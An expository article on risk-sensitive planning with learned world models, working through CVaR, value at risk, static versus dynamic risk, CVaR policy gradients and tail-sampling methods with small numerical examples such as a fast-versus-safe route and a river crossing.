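# Risk-sensitive planning with learned models: CVaR, return distributions and worst-case rollouts

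## Learned models, imagined rollouts and measures of tail risk

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns to predict how its environment responds to actions, then uses those predictions to train itself or to plan. Most such agents rank their options by their average predicted outcome, but risk-sensitive agents rank them by their worst predicted outcomes, such as the worst tenth or hundredth.

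The usual motive for risk-sensitive planning is safety. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of a treatment plan that works best for most patients but harms a minority. A doctor may prefer to give up a little of the majority's benefit to avoid that harm, but a plain average over patients doesn't reflect this preference. Adding a large penalty for the harm can make the agent avoid it, but someone has to choose the penalty. Rigter points out that reward functions are already hard to design and that added penalties can obscure what the algorithm is optimising. A risk measure instead changes how the agent aggregates rewards, without changing the rewards themselves.

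### From data to imagined rollouts

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a starting state $s_0$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Running a policy for one episode produces one sequence of states and rewards, and the *return* of the episode is the discounted sum

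$$Z=\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t).$$

Because transitions are random, the return $Z$ is a random variable, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expectation $\mathbb{E}[Z]$. Higher returns are better. Work from finance usually counts losses instead, so its formulas have the signs reversed.

The agent does not know $T$. What it has is a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. From these it fits a *learned model* $\widehat{T}$, also called a world model, typically by maximum likelihood: it picks the model under which the recorded transitions come out as most probable. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, describe the fitting as minimising a loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the recorded next states. Over $N$ transitions,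 numbered by $i$, the loss is

$$L(\widehat{T})=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\widehat{T}(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i).$$

If the agent does not know the reward function either, it fits a second model for it. When the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the agent can estimate transition probabilities by counting. A next state that followed in 2 of 100 recorded tries gets probability 0.02, and one that never followed gets zero. Neural networks interpolate between similar cases, so they rarely give an exact zero. But their loss is still an average over the recorded data, so a transition that makes up one in ten thousand records accounts for one in ten thousand terms in that average.

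The agent can use the model to simulate trajectories, called *imagined rollouts*, without acting in the environment. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the generic procedure. The agent encodes its current observation, the only input the rollout takes from the environment, into a compact internal state. It then samples an action from its policy and the next internal state from the model, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps.

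The first use of these rollouts is to train a policy on them. Dreamer, a family of agents that Oh describes at some length, works in a closed loop. Its world model trains on real trajectories from a replay buffer and learns to predict the next internal state, the reward and whether the episode continues. The agent then rolls its policy forward inside the model. A second network, the critic, learns to predict returns from the imagined states, and the policy learns to choose actions that lead to high predictions. Then the improved policy goes out to collect more real data. (A critic normally outputs one number per state, the expected return. A *distributional value head* outputs a distribution of returns instead.)

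Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO) stays closer to the real data. It simulates short rollouts, stores them in a synthetic dataset, and runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on both real and synthetic data. Each training example comes from the real data with fixed probability $f$ and from the synthetic data otherwise.

The second use is search. The agent proposes many action sequences, rolls each one out in the model, and scores the results. It then executes the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process from the state it observes next. If the model is stochastic, one sequence gives different returns on different rollouts, so the agent needs a rule for turning a set of returns into a score. The usual rule is to take the mean. A risk measure can replace the mean here without any change to the rest of the planner.

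In both training and search, an optimiser will find the places where the model predicts better outcomes than would really occur. Rigter and colleagues call this model exploitation, where the policy settles on actions that the model wrongly predicts to be rewarding. The problem is worst in *offline reinforcement learning*, where the agent has only a fixed dataset and cannot test those predictions by trying the actions.

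### Randomness and ignorance

An agent can be unsure about the outcome of an action for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the environment, and it remains even if the agent knows the MDP perfectly. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little data, and it shrinks as data accumulates. A driver who knows that a mountain pass is icy on one morning in fifty faces aleatoric uncertainty, and one who has never seen the pass in winter faces epistemic uncertainty as well.

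A single fitted model can represent aleatoric uncertainty because it outputs a distribution over next states, but that distribution does not indicate how much data supports it. The common remedy is to fit an *ensemble* of several models to the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce, because the models extrapolate differently, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

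Rigter and colleagues analyse a simple one-dimensional case. Each ensemble member predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_A$ around its own mean, and the means themselves are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_E$. If the agent picks a member at random and samples a next state from it, the sample has variance $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2$. A risk measure applied to such samples therefore penalises both the uncertainty within each member's prediction and the disagreement between members, without distinguishing the two.

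### Two routes, and what value at risk misses

Suppose an agent chooses between two routes. The fast route returns 100 with probability 0.98 and 0 with probability 0.02. The safe route always returns 85. The fast route has a mean of 98, so an agent that maximises the mean takes it.

The oldest of the tail measures in common use is *value at risk*, or VaR. At tail level $\alpha$ it is the $\alpha$-quantile of the return, the smallest value $z$ such that a return of $z$ or less has probability at least $\alpha$:

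$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z : \Pr(Z\le z)\ge\alpha\}.$$

At $\alpha=0.1$, the quantile for the fast route is 100, because a return of 0 or less has a probability of only 0.02 and the next possible return is 100. VaR is therefore 100 for the fast route and 85 for the safe route, which favors the fast route despite the possible disaster. The fast route's VaR would still be 100 if the bad outcome were minus a million, because a quantile only marks where the tail begins.

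VaR can also penalize diversification. A shipper might split a cargo evenly between two fast routes that fail independently, each with probability 0.02. At $\alpha=0.03$, VaR rates a shipment sent entirely on one route at 100. The split shipment loses at least half its value with probability $1-0.98^2=0.0396$, just above 0.03, so VaR gives it a worse rating of 50.

### Three forms of CVaR

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. It has three equivalent definitions that lead to different algorithms, so we work through all three on the fast route.

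The first is the **tail average**. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, write it as an average of quantiles:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du.$$

The worst tenth of the fast route's outcomes consists of all the disasters, which have probability 0.02, plus enough ordinary trips to make up the other 0.08. Their average return is $(0.02\times 0+0.08\times 100)/0.1=80$. The safe route still scores 85, so an agent that maximises CVaR at this level takes it. With a batch of imagined rollouts, the agent does the same calculation by sorting the returns and averaging the lowest tenth.

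Many papers describe CVaR as the expected return given that the return is at or below VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions but not for the fast route, where VaR is 100, every trip returns 100 or less, and the conditional mean is therefore the ordinary mean, 98. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, warned about this and kept the name "expected shortfall" for the quantile average, reserving CVaR for the conditional mean. CVaR came to mean the quantile average after Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended it to distributions with discrete outcomes. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists average value at risk, tail value at risk and superquantile as other names for the same quantity.

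The second form is an **optimisation over a threshold**. It comes from an earlier paper by the same pair, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, who developed it for financial portfolios, in losses and with the level $\beta=1-\alpha$. In returns it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{b}\Big\{\,b-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-Z)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)^+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The term $(b-Z)^+$ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return misses the threshold $b$. Raising $b$ earns credit one for one and costs $1/\alpha$ times the extra expected shortfall.

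On the fast route, no trip falls short of $b$ when $b$ is below 0, so the expression equals $b$. When $b$ is between 0 and 100, only the disaster falls short, with probability 0.02 and a shortfall of $b$. The expression is then $b-10\times0.02\,b=0.8b$, which rises to 80 at $b=100$. Above 100, every trip falls short, and the expression becomes $980-9b$, which falls from 80 as $b$ increases. The maximum is therefore 80, at $b=100$, which is the VaR.

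That last fact holds in general, which is why the formula became so popular. The optimisation finds the quantile, so nobody has to compute it first. The function of $b$ has a single peak or a flat top, so any local maximum is also a global one. A sample average can replace the expectation, so being able to simulate returns is enough. One can also optimise the threshold and the decision together. With the threshold fixed, the objective is an ordinary expectation, which reinforcement learning algorithms can already handle.

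The third form is the **worst expected value within the risk envelope**. Here an imaginary adversary may change the probabilities of the outcomes before the agent takes the mean, within limits:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}[q\,Z]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q\le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\ \ \mathbb{E}[q]=1.$$

The weight $q$ multiplies each outcome's probability. The *risk envelope* is the set of all weightings that raise no outcome's probability by a factor of more than $1/\alpha$ and keep the probabilities summing to one. With $\alpha=0.1$, the largest factor is 10. The adversary applies it to the disaster, raising its probability from 0.02 to 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the ordinary trips, about 0.82 times their original 0.98. The expected return under the new probabilities is $0.2\times0+0.8\times100=80$. The adversary cannot change the expected return of the safe route, because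 every outcome there is 85.

*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) derives the worst weighting for a continuous distribution, which puts weight $1/\alpha$ on the worst tail and zero on everything else. The 0.82 comes from the same rule in discrete form. Of the 98 percentage points of ordinary trips, 8 fall in the worst tenth and get weight 10, and the other 90 get weight zero, so their average weight is 0.82.

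The choice between the routes depends on $\alpha$ as much as on the routes themselves, and the mathematics does not determine which $\alpha$ to use. For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.02, the fast route's CVaR is $100-2/\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ this is the mean, 98. It falls to 90 at $\alpha=0.2$ and 60 at $\alpha=0.05$, and at 0.02 or below it is 0, the worst case. The two routes tie at $\alpha=2/15$, or about 0.133, so an agent with $\alpha=0.15$ takes the fast route and one with $\alpha=0.1$ takes the other.

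### Families of risk measures

CVaR is both a *coherent* and a *spectral* risk measure. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) calls a risk measure coherent if it satisfies four conditions: an option that is better in every case never rates worse, adding a sure amount shifts the rating by that amount, scaling all outcomes scales the rating by the same factor, and a combination of two options never rates worse than the sum of their ratings. A spectral risk measure, as Acerbi defines it, is a weighted average of the quantiles in which worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones.

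VaR breaks the fourth of Artzner's conditions, as the split shipment showed. CVaR meets all of them, and at $\alpha=0.03$ its value is about 49 for the split shipment and 33 for the single one. Rigter and colleagues note that every coherent measure has a risk envelope, so any of them, including CVaR, can be described in terms of an adversary who shifts probabilities within limits.

### Once per episode or at every step

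The two-route choice involves a single random event. Real episodes involve many, and then one has to decide where the risk measure applies. *Static* risk applies it once, to the return of the whole episode. *Dynamic* risk, also called nested or iterated risk, applies it afresh at every step to the value of the next state. Rigter and colleagues give the recursion for a policy $\pi$:

$$V(s)=R(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\min_{q}\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,q(s')\,V(s'),$$

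where $q$ ranges over the envelope for that one transition. It is the usual equation for the value of a state, with an adversary inserted at each step.

Static and dynamic CVaR can differ even in tiny problems. Rigter describes a two-step process with two equally likely transitions at each step, which gives four equally likely endings. Written as returns instead of costs, the two worst endings are −4 and −2. Static CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ is the average over the worst half of the episodes, which is −3. Dynamic CVaR at the same level counts only the worse transition at each step, which always leads to the −4 ending.

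Dynamic risk compounds across steps. Three bad transitions in a row, each with probability 0.1, have a joint probability of one in a thousand, but a nested CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ can treat the whole sequence as certain. Rigter objects that dynamic risk can therefore be much more conservative than static risk, and harder to interpret. A static $\alpha$ of 0.1 means "the worst tenth of episodes", which one can explain to a regulator, while a per-step $\alpha$ of 0.1 has no such interpretation. The advantage of dynamic risk is that it has a recursion that suits standard algorithms, whereas static risk is time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent's ranking of risks may change partway through an episode.

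### The model's probabilities and the world's

The probabilities used so far, 0.98 and 0.02, are the true ones. An agent that judges imagined rollouts has only the model $\widehat{T}$, so the reweighting acts on the model's probabilities, which match the true ones only as far as the model is accurate.

In a paper on why certain dynamic programming methods for CVaR fail, Godbout and Durand point out that the envelope's weights are multiplicative, so they only affect events with nonzero probability. At $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can make a disaster ten times as likely as it is under the model, but a disaster with zero probability under the model stays at zero.

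A *hazard* is a rare transition that leads to a very low return. A learned model can get a hazard wrong in two ways that matter for tail objectives. An *underweighted hazard* has a positive probability in the model, but one that is too low. A *missing hazard* has zero probability, or so little that no rollout ever samples it. The adversary can still raise the probability of an underweighted hazard by multiplying it.

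The factor $1/\alpha$ can also amplify errors. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study agents that learn their reward function from human comparisons, some of which an attacker has flipped. They observe that an error concentrated on the worst trajectories can do much more damage under CVaR than under the mean, because the envelope may give those trajectories up to $1/\alpha$ times their original weight. The same arithmetic applies to a model that mispredicts what happens in bad states, which a tail objective weights most heavily and for which the model has the fewest training examples.

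Every method that combines a learned model with a tail objective tries to guard against the worst outcomes in the model, but this may not protect the agent from the worst outcomes in the world. Where it does not, the question is whether something else the agent has, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, can compensate.

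## Optimising the worst outcomes among imagined returns

The simplest way to make a model-based agent cautious is to change its objective and keep the learned model, the policy network's architecture and the rollout code the same. The agent simulates a batch of whole episodes, sorts them by return, and adjusts its policy to raise the average return of the worst fraction $\alpha$.

The main reason to optimise the worst outcomes in a model is that crashes in imagined rollouts use only computing time. An agent that learns from real experience at $\alpha=0.01$ has to run a hundred episodes for each one it learns from, and the episodes it learns from are the crashes.

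### A gradient for the worst episodes

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. They run the policy, then shift $\theta$ to make the actions from high-return episodes more probable. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015) derived the equivalent update for CVaR in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*.

Let $f_\theta(z)$ be the probability density of the return under the policy, $\nu$ its VaR at level $\alpha$, and $-B$ the lowest possible return. By definition,

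$$\int_{-B}^{\nu} f_\theta(z)\,dz=\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-B}^{\nu} z\,f_\theta(z)\,dz.$$

A change in $\theta$ moves both the density and the cut-off $\nu$. Differentiating the two equations gives

$$\int_{-B}^{\nu}\nabla f_\theta\,dz+f_\theta(\nu)\nabla\nu=0,\qquad \nabla\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\int_{-B}^{\nu} z\,\nabla f_\theta\,dz+\nu f_\theta(\nu)\nabla\nu\Big].$$

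The first equation gives $f_\theta(\nu)\nabla\nu$, and substituting it into the second leaves $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-B}^{\nu}(z-\nu)\nabla f_\theta\,dz$. Since $\nabla f_\theta=f_\theta\nabla\log f_\theta$, the integral is an average over the tail, which the agent can estimate by sampling.

Nobody knows the density of the return in a realistic problem, but the same argument works for whole trajectories. The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum of terms for the transitions and terms for the actions, and only the action terms depend on $\theta$. So

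$$\nabla\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\Big[(Z-\nu)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\ \Big|\ Z\le\nu\Big].$$

The transition probabilities have dropped out, so any simulator will do, including a neural network that only produces samples.

The earlier choice was between a fast route, which returns 100 with probability 0.98 and 0 with probability 0.02, and a safe route, which always returns 85. If the policy picks the fast route with probability $p=0.5$, and $\alpha=0.1$, one update goes as follows.

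1. Roll out the policy $N=1{,}000$ times. About 500 rollouts return 85, 490 return 100, and 10 end in disaster and return 0.
2. Sort the returns. The 100th from the bottom is 85, which serves as the estimate $\hat\nu$ of the VaR.
3. Give each rollout at or below $\hat\nu$ the weight $(Z_i-\hat\nu)/(\alpha N)$. A disaster gets $-85/100=-0.85$ and a safe trip gets 0. The rollouts above $\hat\nu$ drop out.
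4. Multiply each weight by the gradient of the log-probability of that rollout's actions, and add up. The only parameter here is $p$, and the gradient of $\log p$ is $1/p=2$, so the total is $10\times(-0.85)\times2=-17$.
5. Move $p$ a small step in that direction, which is down.

The exact CVaR of this policy is $85-17p$, so the estimate is right. The proof assumes continuous returns, and for discrete ones Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a little smooth noise. No weight in step 3 is ever positive, so the update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely, in proportion to how bad they were, and never directly reinforces a good episode.

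Subtracting $\hat\nu$ is essential because running the ordinary policy-gradient update on only the worst episodes gives a biased gradient, even though ordinary policy gradients are unbiased with or without a constant subtracted from the return. Tamar and colleagues test the update without the subtraction on a return that is normal with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1, at $\alpha=0.5$. The true gradient is 1, but the estimate averages $1-0.8\,\theta$, which has the wrong sign once $\theta$ exceeds about 1.25. (The paper prints a plus in place of the minus, but the conclusion is the same.) If all returns are positive, this update reinforces every episode in the tail, including the disasters.

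Even the correct update only climbs to a local optimum, and the two-route example has a bad one at $p=1$. If the policy starts instead at $p=0.95$, the worst hundred rollouts are about 19 disasters, 50 safe trips and 31 ordinary fast trips, so $\hat\nu$ is 100. Each safe trip falls 15 short of $\hat\nu$, so the update moves probability away from safe trips. The gradient is $+130$, and the policy drifts to $p=1$, where CVaR is 80, although $p=0$ would give 85. This happens because the threshold formula for CVaR is a maximum over expressions that are linear in $p$, which makes the graph of CVaR against $p$ bowl-shaped, with peaks at the two ends. An agent that starts from a policy trained on the mean starts near the lower peak, at $p=1$.

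Tamar and colleagues tested their method on Tetris, with scores of 1, 4, 8 and 16 for clearing one to four lines at once, so waiting for a big clear could score more but was risky. With $\alpha=0.05$ and 1,000 games per update, the CVaR policy gave up some average score for better results in the worst 5% of games. It avoided deep wells between columns, which bring high scores when a piece fills them but otherwise raise the stack. The experiment used the rules of Tetris to generate games, so it tests the optimiser without any model error.

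### Why the best plan can change halfway

Static CVaR is calculated over the return of the whole episode, which causes problems for methods that work backwards from the last decision. Suppose an agent has to make a delivery across a river. On half of all days the bridge is open and the return is 90. On the other half it is closed, and the agent chooses between a detour that always returns 40 and a ferry that is equally likely to sail, returning 100, or not sail, returning 0. There is no discounting, and $\alpha=0.5$.

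An agent compares two plans the evening before. If it plans to take the detour, every day in the worst half returns 40. If it plans to take the ferry, the worst half consists of the days with cancelled sailings, which are a quarter of all days, and an equal number of open-bridge days, so the average return is $(0+90)/2=45$. The agent therefore plans to take the ferry. In the morning the bridge is closed, and the agent applies the same CVaR to the remaining outcomes. The detour now scores 40 and the ferry 0, so the agent prefers the detour.

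This is called time inconsistency. Ordinary dynamic programming chooses the best action at the last decision, holds that choice fixed, and moves back a step. Here it would choose the detour and end up with 40 instead of 45.

Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, restore dynamic programming with the threshold form of CVaR. Their paper is in costs, but in returns the problem reads

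$$\max_\pi\max_b\Big\{b-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(b-Z)^+\big]\Big\}=\max_b\Big\{b-\frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi\mathbb{E}\big[(b-Z)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Both operations on the left are maximisations, so their order doesn't matter. For a fixed $b$, the inner problem is to minimise an ordinary expectation, the expected shortfall below $b$. The agent only needs to remember how much of the threshold it still has to earn. It starts with $b_0=b$ and after each reward $r_t$ updates

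$$b_{t+1}=\frac{b_t-r_t}{\gamma}.$$

With the pair $(s_t,b_t)$ as the state, the problem is a standard MDP whose only cost comes at the end. The agent solves it for each starting threshold and keeps the best one.

At the closed bridge with $b=90$, the ferry has an expected shortfall of 45 and the detour has one of 50, so the agent plans the evening before to take the ferry and still chooses it in the morning. The score is $90-2\times(0.5\times45)=45$. With $b=40$, the agent would take the detour and score 40, so the outer search selects $b=90$. Bäuerle and Ott interpret this as a time-consistent form of the criterion, in which the agent keeps its threshold instead of reapplying the same $\alpha$.

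This approach needs an extra continuous variable, which makes the table of values much larger. For a neural network policy, the variable is just one more input, though Tamar and colleagues left it out in Tetris and still got sensible play.

Static CVaR also ignores outcomes outside the tail. In one of Bäuerle and Ott's examples, two policies have the same CVaR even though one incurs an unnecessary cost on the lucky branch, because episodes on that branch are never among the worst half. Rigter therefore proposes optimising the mean among the policies with the best CVaR.

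### An adversary with a budget

The risk envelope describes CVaR as a worst case over reweighted outcomes. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, carry this over to the individual transitions of an episode. An adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by factors $\delta_t$, subject to one limit on every trajectory:

$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

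The static CVaR at level $\alpha$ equals the worst expected return an adversary can cause by changing transition probabilities, if the factors by which it raises them along a trajectory multiply to at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary can make a sequence of three one-in-ten transitions at most ten times as likely, which raises its probability from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. A nested CVaR at the same level allows a factor of 10 at each step, so it could make all three transitions certain.

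Perhaps the best theoretical argument for optimising CVaR in a learned model is that the policy's CVaR at level $\alpha$ in the model can be a lower bound on its true expected return. The bound holds if no trajectory is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely in the world as in the model. Long episodes can break this condition even when the model is nearly right at each step, because the errors multiply. If every transition along some path is 5% more likely in the world than in the model, the path is more than 10 times as likely after 48 steps, which exceeds the limit for $\alpha = 0.1$.

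The guarantee also concerns the true *mean*. To protect the worst tenth of real episodes against a tenfold error, an agent needs $\alpha=0.1\times0.1=0.01$ in the model. No value of $\alpha$ protects against a hazard that is missing from the model.

Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm. Instead of a running threshold, it adds the current tail level $y$ to the state, starting from $y=\alpha$:

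$$V(s,y)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{q}\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\,V\big(s',\,y\,q(s')\big)\Big],$$

where $q$ ranges over the CVaR envelope at level $y$. If the adversary spends part of its budget on a transition, the level after that transition rises towards 1, where the agent just maximises the mean. The level always stays between 0 and 1, and one computation yields policies for every $\alpha$ at once. The method became popular.

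It is also wrong in general, as *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved. The recursion correctly evaluates a fixed policy but can fail when it maximises over actions. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds. In the recursion, the adversary must divide its budget between the next states before the agent picks an action there, so the agent can respond to the adversary. Any error therefore makes the computed value too high.

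The river crossing shows the gap. Against the detour, the adversary's best move is to make the bridge closure certain, for a score of 40. Against the ferry, it does better to leave the closure at one half and spend its budget on the cancellation, for a score of 45. In the recursion it has to hedge between the two. It raises the closure to $5/6$, which makes the tail level at the closed bridge $5/6$ as well. At that level the ferry and the detour are both worth 40, so the computed value is

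$$\tfrac56\times40+\tfrac16\times90\approx48.3.$$

No policy achieves this. And since the two actions tie, the algorithm may well return the detour, whose real CVaR is 40.

Hau and colleagues show that a finer grid of tail levels does not remove the error. They list several later algorithms with the same error, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They suspect that the mistake lasted so long because the recursion does work for policy evaluation. Bäuerle and Ott's running threshold is unaffected because it swaps two maximisations rather than a maximum and a minimum. Feinberg and Ding (2022), in *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs*, instead define a new risk measure around a robust MDP whose state includes the tail level, and give an algorithm that optimises this measure.

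### How many rollouts the tail needs

The policy gradient avoids these problems of dynamic programming, but it needs samples from the tail. With 1,000 rollouts and $\alpha=0.01$, the gradient estimate uses only the ten worst rollouts, and one of those only supplies the baseline $\hat\nu$.

Suppose the model contains a hazard that occurs with probability 0.001 per episode. The chance that a batch of 1,000 imagined episodes misses it is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Another 37% of batches contain it once, 18% twice, and 8% three times or more. On average, the hazard accounts for one tenth of the worst hundredth of episodes, but its share in any given batch is usually zero, one tenth or two tenths. Each update is therefore very noisy, although the noise averages out over a long training run.

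More rollouts help but take more compute. It takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing this hazard at least once, and 10,000 to see it ten times on average. Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias of their gradient estimate shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$, so halving this bound on the bias takes four times as many rollouts. Running 10,000 rollouts per update may be practical with a fast learned model but probably isn't with a large video model.

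*Importance sampling* is the standard alternative. The agent simulates from altered probabilities that make bad episodes common, then multiplies each episode's contribution by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one. In Tetris with $\alpha=0.01$ and 200 games per update, the tail contained only two games, and importance sampling more than doubled the speed of convergence. Tamar and colleagues say that choosing the altered probabilities typically requires knowledge of the domain.

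### Bad conditions and good strategies

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) identifies a problem that more rollouts do not solve, called *blindness to success*. A half-trained agent's worst episodes mostly result from its own mistakes, so an optimiser that uses only those episodes may never learn from the ones in which the agent did well.

The main illustration is a maze with a short path and a long path to a target worth 16 points. Each step subtracts a point, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path takes a toll that averages 32 points and is sometimes far larger. Across all episodes on the short path, the toll averages 6.4 points, so the short path has the better mean return. In the worst 5% of those episodes, the toll averages about 76 points, so the long path has the better CVaR.

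With the standard CVaR gradient at $\alpha=0.05$, the agent learned neither path. During training it took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but none of those was among the worst 5%. The worst episodes were nearly always ones in which the agent wandered until it had lost 32 points. They all had the same return, so $\hat\nu$ was also $-32$, every weight $(Z_i-\hat\nu)$ was zero, and learning stopped.

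Greenberg and colleagues prove that such a plateau is very hard to leave. If the lowest returns are identical across a fraction $\beta$ of episodes, with $\beta>\alpha$, the probability of escaping within $n$ updates is at most $n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$, where $N$ is the number of episodes per update. With $N=400$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.25$, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. A larger batch makes escape less likely, because the estimated quantile falls on the plateau more reliably.

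Their remedy has two parts. The first is a *soft risk level*. Training starts at $\alpha'=1$, which gives the ordinary mean, and lowers $\alpha'$ linearly until it reaches the target after 80% of the updates, so the optimiser also learns from successful episodes early on.

The second is a sampler based on the *cross-entropy method*, a standard technique for simulating rare events. It controls some conditions of the training environment. In the maze, these are how often the guard appears and the average toll. After each batch, the sampler shifts its distribution towards the conditions that came with the lowest returns, and importance weights correct for the shift. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution, in case the dangerous conditions change as the agent improves.

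The agent learned the long path only with both the sampler and the soft risk level. With only the sampler, it stayed blind to the long path. With only the soft risk level, it saw the long path but settled on the short one, as a policy trained on the mean would. Starting the standard method from a mean-trained policy also led to the short path, which is the same problem as with the two routes at $p=0.95$.

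The other two tests were less artificial. In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic leader who braked hard with probability 0.002 at each of 20 decisions per episode, so about 4% of episodes included hard braking. At $\alpha=0.01$, the combined method cut the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the mean-trained agent's rare collisions. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than the mean-trained agent even on CVaR. In a server allocation task, the standard CVaR agent kept eight servers running at all times, while the combined method kept five and added more when demand peaked.

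All three agents were trained and tested in the same simulator, so the gains come from better optimisation and do not show how well the method works when the model is wrong. The method mainly requires control over the training conditions. Imagined rollouts partly meet this requirement, because the agent draws the random numbers itself and can compute the correction for any change it makes to the model's probabilities. But the cross-entropy sampler adjusts a handful of named conditions, and a world model that represents the scene as a few hundred abstract numbers has no separate variable for a condition such as emergency braking.

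### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and insurance claims, can estimate the tail from moderately poor episodes instead of requiring more tail episodes. For a broad class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes pass a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*, which has a scale parameter $\sigma$ and a shape parameter $\xi$. A larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail.

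Suppose a fraction $p_u$ of returns falls below a threshold $u$. For $\alpha<p_u$ and $\xi<1$ (but not zero), the fitted tail gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx u-\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{(p_u/\alpha)^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right].$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 rollouts return less than $u=50$, and the fit gives $\sigma=10$ and $\xi=0.2$. The formula then gives a CVaR of about $-57$ at $\alpha=0.001$. This estimate uses all 100 rollouts, while the direct estimate at that level would just be the return of the single worst one. However, the result depends heavily on $\xi$, and with $\xi=0.4$ it would be $-188$.

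*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses this estimate to train neural network policies. An earlier version by Davar and colleagues (2025) had to perturb the policy's parameters one at a time to get a gradient, which is impractical for a large network. The new version fits $\sigma$ and $\xi$ from the mean and variance of the shortfalls, so automatic differentiation can pass through the whole calculation. A series of goodness-of-fit tests picks the threshold. If no threshold passes, the algorithm uses the ordinary CVaR estimate for that update.

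In the main test, a trader has sold a call option and tries to limit the loss by trading the underlying share. The share starts at 100 and the option pays out if the price is above 140 after 63 trading days, so a large payout nearly always requires a sudden jump in the price. Both policies were trained at $\alpha=0.001$, one with the ordinary estimate and one with the fitted tail.

Training with the fitted tail progressed faster and more steadily for about the first 15 of 50 passes through the data. After about 20 passes, the two policies had similar CVaR on validation data, and they were nearly indistinguishable on 100,000 ordinary test paths. The fitted-tail policy did better on 3,000 paths selected because the option's payout was in its top 0.1%. Its mean loss on those paths was 10.03, compared with 17.49 for the other policy, and its largest loss was 84.36, compared with 114.27.

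That gap is large but hard to interpret, because Pérez Mendoza and Godin chose the paths by the option's payout rather than by each policy's own losses. They warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk. The fitted tail ended up with no clear advantage on the quantity that both policies were trained to optimise, but its advantage on extreme paths persisted at every training size from 50,000 to 400,000 paths.

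The setting also suits the method. At the simulated rate of one jump in ten years, about 2.5% of the 63-day paths contain a jump. The worst 0.1% of payouts therefore fall well inside that group, and the largest jumps continue the pattern of the smaller ones. Extrapolation is reasonable when extreme losses come from the same process as moderate ones, as is often the case with traffic delays and losses from price swings.

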